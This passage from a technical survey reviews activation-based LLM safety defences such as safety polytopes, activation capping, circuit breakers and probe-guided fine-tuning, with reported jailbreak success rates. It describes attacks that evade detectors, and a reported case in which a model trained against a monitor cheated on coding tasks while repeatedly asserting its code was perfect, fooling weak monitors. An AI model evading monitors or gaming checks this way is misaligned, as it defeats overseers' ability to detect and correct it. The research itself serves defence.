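Chen and colleagues conclude that successful defence requires a good geometric model of the activations, but their experiment doesn't show that the polytope's sides have to be flat. Tran and colleagues steered with neural networks that have curved boundaries, and in their tests the attack success rate on Ministral was 0.8%, compared with 23.9% for the polytope. They trained the networks with a margin loss much like the polytope's, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained theirs as a standard classifier. The loss and the steering rule may therefore matter more than the shape of the boundary.

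Another experiment kept the detector fixed and changed only the correction. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time without a defence. Adding a fixed vector whenever the detector triggered reduced the rate to 18.2%, and removing a fixed direction instead reduced it to 12.5%. The full method, which computes a new correction for each activation, reduced it to zero.

Steering harms performance on ordinary questions much less than blocking does. Chen and colleagues also used the polytope as a plain detector that replaced the next token with "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside the region. This stopped more attacks on Ministral than steering did, with an average attack success rate of 0.2%. But Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The polytope was evidently raising many false alarms on exam questions. With steering, the same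 false alarms did almost no harm, presumably because the activations were only slightly outside the region and needed little change.

### What the facets respond to

Training uses only two labels, safe and unsafe, so the facets are not explicitly trained to specialise in different kinds of harm. To test whether they specialise anyway, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope on BeaverTails, a set of about 330,000 labelled examples in 14 categories of harm, without using the category labels. They then measured how much each facet's violations reveal about each category.

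Without the concept encoder, individual facets responded to many categories, and one was strongly associated with eight. With the encoder, strong associations were more often confined to one category. The researchers also hid particular words to see which facets reacted. In texts about child abuse, one facet was most sensitive to words about kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

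The results are scaled so that the best facet for each category always scores 1. A high score therefore means only that a facet is informative compared with the others, all of which could be weak. Many facets also rarely activated in training.

Adding facets reduced attack success up to a point. It fell below 0.1% on Llama2 with 20 facets, and the other two models improved until about 30. However, one facet labelled BeaverTails as a whole almost as accurately as the full polytope (81.2% compared with 82.2% on Llama2). The extra facets helped more in a few categories, especially animal abuse, where accuracy on Llama2 rose from 60% to 93%, and misinformation, where it rose from 55% to 75.5%.

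The encoder's benefit varied just as much between models. Seven attacks on Ministral had an average success rate of 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it. On Qwen2, the rate was below 1% with or without it.

### What the guarantee covers

An activation inside the region always satisfies the learned inequalities, which is easy to check, but this does not guarantee that the model's answer is safe.

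One reason is that the inequalities may not cover every kind of harm. If the two-dimensional example had a third feature that tracked a kind of harm missing from the training data, the point (1, 0.5, 9) would still satisfy f1 ≤ 1 and f2 ≤ 1, because no facet involves the third feature. The boundaries are also imperfect on familiar data. The Llama2 polytope had an accuracy of 91.2%, so it put about one in eleven held-out activations on the wrong side.

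The check also comes partway through the computation, and the layers after layer 20 go on to transform the activation and add information from earlier tokens. Tran and colleagues prove that each correction in their own method reduces the violation of the learned constraints, under assumptions about how activations change from one token to the next. They likewise state that this gives no worst-case guarantee about the text. The theorem also doesn't ensure that an activation is inside the safe region after one correction, and the polytope's 100 steps don't ensure this either.

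Chen and colleagues derive a bound on how much training data a polytope needs. The amount grows slightly faster than the number of facets, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples. But the bound holds only if some polytope separates the safe and unsafe examples perfectly, and only for new examples from the same source as the training data. Neither condition is likely to hold when someone is trying to get past the defence.

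Later tests on less familiar inputs gave much worse results. In the original experiment, the same harmful requests could appear in both training and testing, with different attack wording. Tran and colleagues trained the polytope on 320 harmful behaviours and tested it on 80 others. The attack success rate fell from 51.2% to 23.9% on Ministral and from 23.9% to 5.4% on Qwen2, but rose slightly on Llama2, from 6.1% to 6.9%. Under Adaptive Attack, the success rate was between 63% and 76% on all four models they tested, about the same as with no defence.

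These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who used one steering strength for every model, whereas Chen and colleagues had tuned it for each. The developers tried other strengths on Gemma, with little effect, but not on the three original models, so some of the gap may come from the choice of strength. Even so, the original results probably overstate how well the polytope handles new kinds of harm.

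The polytope also does poorly as a detector when attackers know how it works. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it and three other detectors that read a model's internal signals, and reports that attackers with full knowledge of the defence drive detection rates to near zero.

### From flat facets to cones

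In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (July 2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues replaced the flat facets with cones. They reasoned that the unsafe activations in some categories may cluster around a particular direction. A cone can fit such a cluster more closely than a flat facet, which marks everything beyond it as unsafe.

Each cone has a tip a, an axis u of length 1 and an angle α between the axis and the side. Its score for a point z is

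s = (z − a) · u − ‖z − a‖ cos α,

and the point is unsafe if s is positive, which means that it lies inside the cone. At α = 90° the cosine is zero and the cone opens out into a flat facet. Take the facet f1 ≤ 1 again, with the tip at (1, 0) and the axis pointing along (1, 0). The point (1.4, 0.5) is about 51° off the axis as seen from the tip. It breaks the flat facet and lies inside a 60° cone, but it is outside a 45° cone and would therefore count as safe.

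When Uehara and colleagues trained the angle and the axis together from the start, the angle tended to widen to 90°, which turned the cone back into a flat facet. They avoided this by fitting the axis first, then the angle, then both. The resulting cones for child abuse and self-harm had angles of about 50°. Most others had angles between 70° and 90°, which is close to flat.

Cones brought small gains. The published accuracies for the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B compare both shapes in 12 categories, using the same kind of starting point for each. Cones did better in five, worse in five and equally well in two. Accuracy changed by more than half a percentage point only for child abuse, where it rose from 95.7% to 97.4%. On the base version, which has had no instruction training, cones raised accuracy by nearly five points for violence and for unethical behaviour.

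Cones had a more consistent advantage when a single model was trained on all 14 categories, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 94.0% for flat facets. Averaged over the categories, cones flagged 3.8% of safe examples, compared with 7.9% for flat facets, but missed 5.7% of unsafe ones, compared with 5.3%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat facets' lower accuracy to their weight vectors, which had very different lengths, while the cones' axes all had length 1. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the scaling of these vectors as much as the shape of the cones.

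With a full sparse autoencoder as the encoder, two flat facets per category were enough for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. The best number had ranged from 5 to 25 with random starting directions on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The simpler setup sometimes lowers accuracy. On Qwen2, accuracy for the child abuse category dropped from 93.1% to 83.3%.

These results are all for classification on data like the training data. Uehara and colleagues did not test the cones on jailbreaks or use them for steering. A more accurate boundary may not steer better, since the neural network did worse than the original polytope. They did test flat facets as a filter on 482 prompts to Qwen2. The share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, but the share of helpful answers allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%, a poor trade for most services.

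### GAVEL: rules over detected elements

Training determines what each facet of a polytope means. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) has people choose the concepts instead. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, discussing taxation or telling the user to click on something. A person then writes rules that combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a fake tax-authority scam is "threatens AND taxation". The rule for phishing requires the model to be creating content and at least one of three other elements to be present, such as telling someone to click on a link.

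To train the detector, the researchers collected short example sentences for each element. They asked the model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and recorded activations from the attention parts of several layers. A small network learned to give a separate probability for each element at each token. A new rule that uses existing elements needs no further training.

GAVEL's rules follow a different logic from a polytope, where breaking any one facet makes an activation unsafe. Suppose f1 measures threats and f2 measures talk of taxation, and that only high values of both together indicate a scam. Then the safe region should include (3, 0.5), a threat without taxes, and (0.5, 3), taxes without a threat, but exclude their midpoint, (1.75, 1.75). No polytope in these two features can do this, because a polytope contains the midpoint of any two points inside it. The concept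 encoder could fix this only by supplying a new feature for the combination. GAVEL's rules also look at a whole conversation, so the threat and the mention of tax can come several messages apart.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the detector on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. Each had 100 test conversations that broke the rule and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. The detector caught about 92% of the misuse, with an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate never above 2%. A classifier trained on activations from whole misuse categories had an AUROC of 0.97 and an average false-positive rate of 7%, so the detector improved on it mainly by raising fewer false alarms. The detector added less than 1% to the time per token. With training examples only in English, it still caught at least 86% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin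 in the four categories tested.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, which probably made the task easier. On ordinary conversations from two public collections, the false-positive rates were 0.8% and 8.8%. A rate of 8.8% would be far too high for a service where misuse is rare. In these tests, a rule usually counted as violated once each of its elements had appeared anywhere in the conversation, so unrelated elements are more likely to add up to a violation in a long conversation.

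Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried disguising the misuse, for example by surrounding it with harmless chat. GAVEL still caught more than 85% of it in every category, while GPT-4, judging the text, caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions. Rozenfeld and colleagues left for future work the harder case of an attacker who knows the rules and tries to cause the harm without triggering the elements.

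## Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

A chat model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, but it has also learned to imitate many other characters from its training text, and users can often get it to play one that gives harmful answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual character. Their method, *activation capping*, uses this direction to keep the model close to that character. The direction doesn't come from examples of harmful text, which the Safety Polytope needs for training, or from lists of the elements of each kind of misuse, which people must write for GAVEL.

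### Deriving the axis

The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and engineer to oracle and ghost, with five instructions for playing each. Under every instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A second language model sorted the 1,200 answers for each role by whether the first model was fully in character, still identified itself as an AI, or had not taken on the role. For each role with at least ten answers fully in character, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers to get one vector per role. They also averaged the activations from 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. They did this for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

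The *Assistant Axis* is another difference in means:

a = d − (1/R) Σ_i r_i

Here d is the average activation when the model answers as itself, r_i is the vector for role i, and R is the number of roles. Dividing a by its length gives the unit vector v. Each layer has its own v.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most without using labels, also suggests that the Assistant Axis is a natural direction to measure. Lu and colleagues applied it to the role vectors and found characters such as bards and ghosts at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordering of the roles was very similar in all three models. The default assistant lay almost at the end of the range on this component, but nearer the middle on the others. The first component's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis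 was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues still recommend the difference in means, because the first component did not have this meaning in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B.

A high projection on the axis means the model is answering as itself, and a low one means it is playing someone else. Steering confirmed that the direction affects behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it said it was Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

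The projection doesn't identify which character the model is playing. In the tests, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant. The projection may not even be specific to characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only for measurement. It describes a group of features that were rarely active in assistant answers, more active in role-play and most active in stories. Steering with these features moved the model along the axis, so a low projection may partly reflect that the model is writing fiction.

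### Setting a floor

Activation capping applies this rule to each token's activation h:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is its lowest allowed value. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

Take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3) again, with τ = 3. The projection is 2, so the minimum is −1 and the rule adds v once. The result is (2.6, 1.8, 3), which has a projection of exactly 3. Simply adding v every time would give the same result here, but not for other activations:

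| Projection before | After capping at τ = 3 | After adding v |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The fixed vector is too weak in the first row and unnecessary in the last. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, justifies capping on the grounds that constant steering towards the assistant could reduce jailbreaks but might damage the model's abilities. Capping resembles the polytope's correction with only one boundary, but uses a short formula instead of a search.

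The name "activation capping" is slightly misleading, since a cap is usually an upper limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" in its usual sense. It applies both to a model's written reasoning, with caps to limit unwanted content and floors to add references to the developer's specification.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses for each model, some from the default assistant and others from alternative characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). They did not report capping results for Gemma.

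Lu and colleagues say that the average assistant response also lies near the 25th percentile, so the floor is close to the assistant's typical value. This is surprising because the dataset is full of role-play, so the assistant should be near the top. The percentile may be counted down from the assistant's end of the axis. Either way, a floor at the assistant's average would change many ordinary responses, perhaps about half, though most of those changes should be small.

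### Results on persona-based jailbreaks

The main test used 1,100 prompts covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt told the model to play a character likely to help with some kind of harm, then asked a harmful question. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without a character. A language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

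Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. It caused no measured loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved some scores.

If 65% to 88% of these attacks succeeded without capping, a 60% reduction means that roughly 26% to 35% still succeeded with it. That is a big improvement, but the rate is still far higher than for plainly asked questions, so capping could not be a model's only safeguard.

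The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreak prompts and benchmarks on which they report the results. Luck in the choice of prompts probably matters little, because the standard error on 1,100 prompts is at most about 1.5 percentage points. A bigger concern is that the settings may suit this kind of attack in particular, since all the attacks asked the model to adopt a character, which is what the axis measures.

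The benchmarks also have gaps. The emotional intelligence test had only 171 questions, too few to reveal a small loss. None of the four tests measured fiction or harmless role-play, where a floor seems most likely to interfere because the model has to move away from its usual character, for example to write a novelist's villain convincingly. In one example, capped Qwen still played a broker of inside information, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

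### Persona drift without an attack

A model can also leave its usual character without anyone trying to make it, which Lu and colleagues call *persona drift*. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. During coding and writing help, the projections mostly stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they fell much lower. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

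Projections tended to be low after emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a particular literary voice, and high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the latest message rather than on momentum from earlier turns, and long conversations drift because users' messages change. In the insider-trading conversation, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought uncapped Qwen back into the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time, after answering all the earlier ones.

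To test whether a low projection predicts harm, the researchers began conversations with one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful question. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The projection in the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, so it accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role, and the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel. A monitor based on the axis would therefore flag many harmless characters, and a constraint based on it would pull the angel back toward the assistant end along with the demon.

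Lu and colleagues also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. With capping, Qwen hedged appropriately. In another, Llama had encouraged a distressed user's withdrawal from other people and failed to recognise a mental health emergency. With capping, Llama identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with others. These are single examples with simulated users. The replays kept the original user messages, so they can't show how a person would have responded to the better answers.

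Models may drift more during coding than these experiments suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding-agent sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably reverse the drift. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the models' usual manner. Unlike capping, this method needs no access to activations.

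### Other languages and other uses

The original axis came from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the derivation for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the direction replicates well even from a much smaller sample. Axes from the other languages had similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other.

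The threshold transferred even less well. Yoo and colleagues used the English axis to measure the model's average position when answering as itself in each language. This average was below the English floor in all 30 other languages, and generally furthest below in those with little text on the web. An operator who used the English settings worldwide would therefore change the model's ordinary behaviour in every other language, most of all where the model is already weakest. The researchers did not run capping to measure the damage. The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language.

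They tested ordinary steering against one well-known persona jailbreak, translated into nine languages. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of clearly harmful help by 55%, from 51.1% to 22.9%. This supports the claim that the axis helps against attacks of this type, but because ordinary steering adds a fixed vector, the result is not evidence for capping.

Steering was less useful for everyday advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model's activations changed how often it comforted, challenged or gave practical guidance, but did not reliably improve the advice. Their wider results suggest caution about using the default character as a target, because holding a model to that character also preserves its faults. Three frontier models responded to personal problems with supportive reassurance at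 least 91% of the time, compared with 46% for human advisers.

### When steering weakens safety

Steering can also disturb safeguards it was not meant to affect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering consistently changed how often jailbreaks worked, and links these changes to partial overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction.

Adding s units of a vector changes the projection onto the refusal direction by s times the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is −0.3, adding 10 units lowers the refusal projection by 3, even if the vector was chosen for another purpose.

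*Steering Externalities* (2026) proposes another mechanism, in which steering changes the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens strongly affect whether the model refuses, so a vector that favours a helpful or structured opening makes a refusal less likely. The rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), vectors taken from models fine-tuned on insecure examples caused harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples, while vectors from secure fine-tuning did not. The paper recommends testing the model with steering switched on, because tests of the weights alone would miss such effects.

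The Assistant Axis seems relatively safe in this respect. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5 7B. Pushing activations 10 units towards the assistant would therefore lower the refusal projection by only about 1.2 in Llama and 0.6 in Qwen. Later layers could amplify this change, so a capped model still needs to be tested on plain harmful requests.

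The same measurements suggest that capping can miss a shift towards compliance. Zhong and Li also derived a direction for a compliant persona that gives users whatever they ask for. Steering Llama along it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the answers were incoherent or only partly harmful. Removing the component along this direction at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%, as expected, since this undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later still restored them to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect. The compliant direction's cosine with the Assistant Axis was about +0.1 in both models. A model that becomes more compliant in this way therefore moves slightly towards the assistant end of the axis, so a floor on that axis would not correct the shift.

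## Circuit breakers and probe-guided fine-tuning

The Safety Polytope and activation capping correct a model's activations each time it runs. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *circuit breaker*, an influential early method that instead trains the constraint into the weights.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but once a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. Circuit breakers target the activations that accompany harmful text. Every successful attack ends with the model writing something harmful, however the request is phrased, so if developers can prevent that step, they don't have to predict the phrasing.

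### Pushing harmful activations off course

The training data combines harmful text with harmless conversations that the model should keep handling as before. For models that already refuse well, the researchers kept only the answers from the harmful examples, because the users' requests would have triggered refusals.

For each piece of text, let h_old be the activation in the original model and h_new the activation in the model during training. Harmful and harmless text have separate losses:

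L_harm = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) and L_keep = ‖h_new − h_old‖₂.

Suppose a harmful text has h_old = (3, 4). If h_new is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the loss is 0.96. Once training has moved the activation to (4, −3), at right angles to the original, the loss is zero. The loss would still be zero at (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1, so it gives no gradient to move the activation past a right angle. Lengthening the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave the loss at 1, because the direction would be the same. For a harmless text with h_old = (1, 2), a drift to (1.3, 2.4) gives a loss of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

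Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Nearly all the weight is on L_harm at first, and it shifts gradually until both count equally. The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

L_harm specifies only where an activation should not point. The later layers may not be able to turn the new direction into coherent text, so the model may produce garbled text instead of a refusal. The researchers therefore checked for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases when they counted refusals of harmless requests.

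"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. With circuit breakers, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama. One of the attacks steered the model's activations away from refusal, and its success rate on Llama fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, hardly changed. An earlier defence that trained Mistral against one attack left the average rate of harmful answers at 31.7% and lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.6 to 6.0.

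Circuit breakers made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. The protection worked best on kinds of harm that resembled the training examples.

Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train probes that stopped an answer as soon as any token looked harmful. They set the thresholds so that both methods refused about the same number of harmless requests. Over five tests on Llama, the average attack success rate was 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks did not target the probes, so the comparison probably makes the probes look more robust than they are.

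A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a stronger version of one of the nine original attacks succeeded 100% of the time, up from at most 15.7%. The attack changes the numbers that represent the input, so it requires access to the model's internals, and Schwinn acknowledges that the result may not carry over to attacks made of ordinary text. Still, it undermines the argument that an attack's form doesn't matter as long as the harmful activations are blocked. *Latent adversarial training*, a related approach, prepares a model for such disturbances by shifting its activations towards bad behaviour during training and teaching it to behave well anyway.

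### Training against a probe

Circuit breakers push an activation away from where it used to be, whether or not the new position is safer. A probe can supply a more specific target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers a mix of harmful and harmless requests, and a detector scores the activation at every token of those answers. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to lower the scores. The detector is either a single linear probe or 16 probes that form a polytope, with an encoder much like the Safety Polytope's.

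The loss is

L = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β · KL,

where n is the number of tokens and z_k(h_t) is the score that probe k gives to the activation at token t. Positive scores mean harmful. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how much this matters.

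Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen started with two models that had no working refusals. One was a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developers had released without any built-in moderation. Any safety the models showed after training must therefore have come from the method.

The method largely failed when the probe was frozen (kept fixed during training). The probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models went on giving harmful answers. Suppose harmful activations lie at +2 along the probe's direction, harmless ones at −2, and the boundary at 0. Training can shift all the activations by −3.5, which puts harmful ones at −1.5 and harmless ones at −5.5. The probe then classifies every token as harmless, although the two groups are as far apart as before and the answers are no better. The researchers saw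 something close to this when they plotted the activations.

They then updated the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples but the new activations. In the example, the updated boundary would move to −3.5, halfway between the two groups, so the shift would have had no benefit. In the real models, the updated probes turned by up to 90° from their original direction during training.

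The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 requests were, as graded by a language model from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. One attack uses a program to search for effective wording, and the other supplies the opening of the model's answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers (750 pairs here).

| Model and training | Plain requests | Search attack | Supplied opening |
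|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama without refusals, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
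| Standard Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The search attack is a weak test here. Both starting models gave less harmful answers under it than when asked plainly, presumably because odd wording doesn't make a model that already complies more harmful. The supplied opening is more informative. It raised standard Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59, but the polytope-trained version's score only from 0.05 to 0.07.

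The researchers considered only training steps where the model kept at least 95% of its average score on three ability tests, and chose the one with the lowest harmfulness on a separate set of requests. Because the threshold applied to the average, a model could still get worse on one test. The polytope-trained Llama, for example, improved at school mathematics but fell from 58% to 51% on a 100-prompt test of following instructions. On Mistral, with matched training data, the method still balanced safety and ability better than steering with either a fixed vector or a polytope.

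A model can score low on harmfulness without refusing. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the updated models' answers to harmful requests. In one case, the model mistook a dangerous request for a cooking question and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many were garbled, especially Mistral's. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 conference paper on the same approach, also describes models that flatter the user and change the subject. The loss penalises harmful activations but includes no examples of good answers to harmful requests, so it is unsurprising that the models gave several kinds of bad answer.

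The results were more coherent when the probes detected dishonesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure, such as when a user wanted an article proving that a dinosaur never existed. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe and to 75% with a polytope of linear probes. This improvement usually came from challenging the false premise, not from changing the subject.

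### How durable the training is

Removing refusal directions from the finished models had little effect. Harmfulness scores on plain requests changed by −0.03 to +0.07 for the four models trained with updated detectors, while the same procedure raised the score of standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. The small changes are within measurement noise, since the Llama trained with an updated probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another on the same requests.

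This resistance may be narrower than it looks. The removal tool measures progress by counting refusals, and these models rarely refuse, so the count gives it little signal. A tool that measured changes of subject and garbled text might do better. The result also depended on how the researchers updated the detector. When they trained a new one from scratch at every step, removal raised the scores of three of the four resulting models by 0.18 to 0.22.

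Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations undid the polytope-trained Llama's safety, raising its score from 0.09 to 0.83. Standard Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same training. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that further training overrides the small set of added weights. A business that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could remove the protection accidentally.

The researchers also caution that they did not adapt their attacks to the method and so cannot establish that the models are secure. They call the results a proof of concept.

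### Whether a probe still works afterwards

Some safety researchers object to training against probes at all, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique". A probe is a useful check on a model partly because nothing in training rewarded the model for passing it. Once developers train against the probe, training can lower the probe's score either by removing the behaviour or by changing how the model represents it so that the probe misses it, and developers can't tell from the score which has happened.

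The frozen probe is a fairly harmless example of the second outcome, because a new probe can find the shifted activations. Updating the probe during training could in principle be worse. Shifting the activations would no longer lower the loss, so training could lower it only by changing the behaviour or by making the behaviour unreadable to any probe of that type. If the behaviour became unreadable, the developers would lose the tool they need to discover this.

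To check for this, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two starting models, and 0.98 and 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. New probes also did well on the models trained against frozen probes, which confirms that the signal had moved rather than disappeared. On other datasets, the AUROC mostly stayed within 0.03 of the starting model's, but in one case it fell from 0.97 to 0.91.

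This is good evidence that the models still represent whether a text is harmful. It is weaker evidence on the original worry, because the answers in the main test came from an existing dataset rather than the trained models. A model could represent harm less clearly in its own text than in other people's. Training was also short, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

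How the probe is used in training may also matter. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to respond less offensively to toxic comments. In one version, a probe picked the most and least toxic of five answers, and the model learned to prefer the least toxic. Because the probe only ranked answers, training got no direct information about how to move the activations past the probe's boundary. New probes trained afterwards had an AUROC of 0.93, or 0.99 when ten probes had done the ranking together. When a classifier that reads text did the ranking instead, the AUROC was only 0.77, even though that training used no probe.

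In another version, the loss included the probe's score as a penalty, as in the 2026 method, and the probe stayed frozen. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 afterwards, compared with 0.97 after the same training without the penalty. Newly trained probes did about as well as before. However, Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so there is less to conceal than with deception.

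Probes can perform worse after further training even when no one trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model underwent ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Developers who rely on a probe need to test it again after any further training, including training unrelated to safety.

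Training against one detector can also make detectors kept out of training less reliable. Aether Research, an AI safety group, found this in 2026 when it trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems that the model could pass by cheating, and penalised it whenever a chosen monitor flagged its answer as suspicious. Some monitors were language models that read the text, and others were probes. Training against a weak language-model monitor sometimes made the probes worse at telling cheating from honest work, and training against a probe degraded the language-model monitors. In one run, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weak monitors then missed the cheating, and the probes flagged everything, including honest code.

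These probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so the decline came from changes in what the model wrote, not in its hidden activations. Training against a strong monitor, however, improved most of the other monitors. The experiments covered one model in one setting and had wide error bars, but they suggest that a held-out detector should be tested before it is trusted as an independent check.

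### Activation Consistency Training

Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains a model on pairs of prompts, each containing a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. The aim is for the disguised version to produce the same activations as the plain one, so that the model refuses both. ACT uses no detector, so the model cannot learn to lower a detector's score. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applies ACT to models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

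The two prompts have different words, so ACT compares only the tokens they share at the end. These are typically about six of the chat system's marker tokens. The loss is

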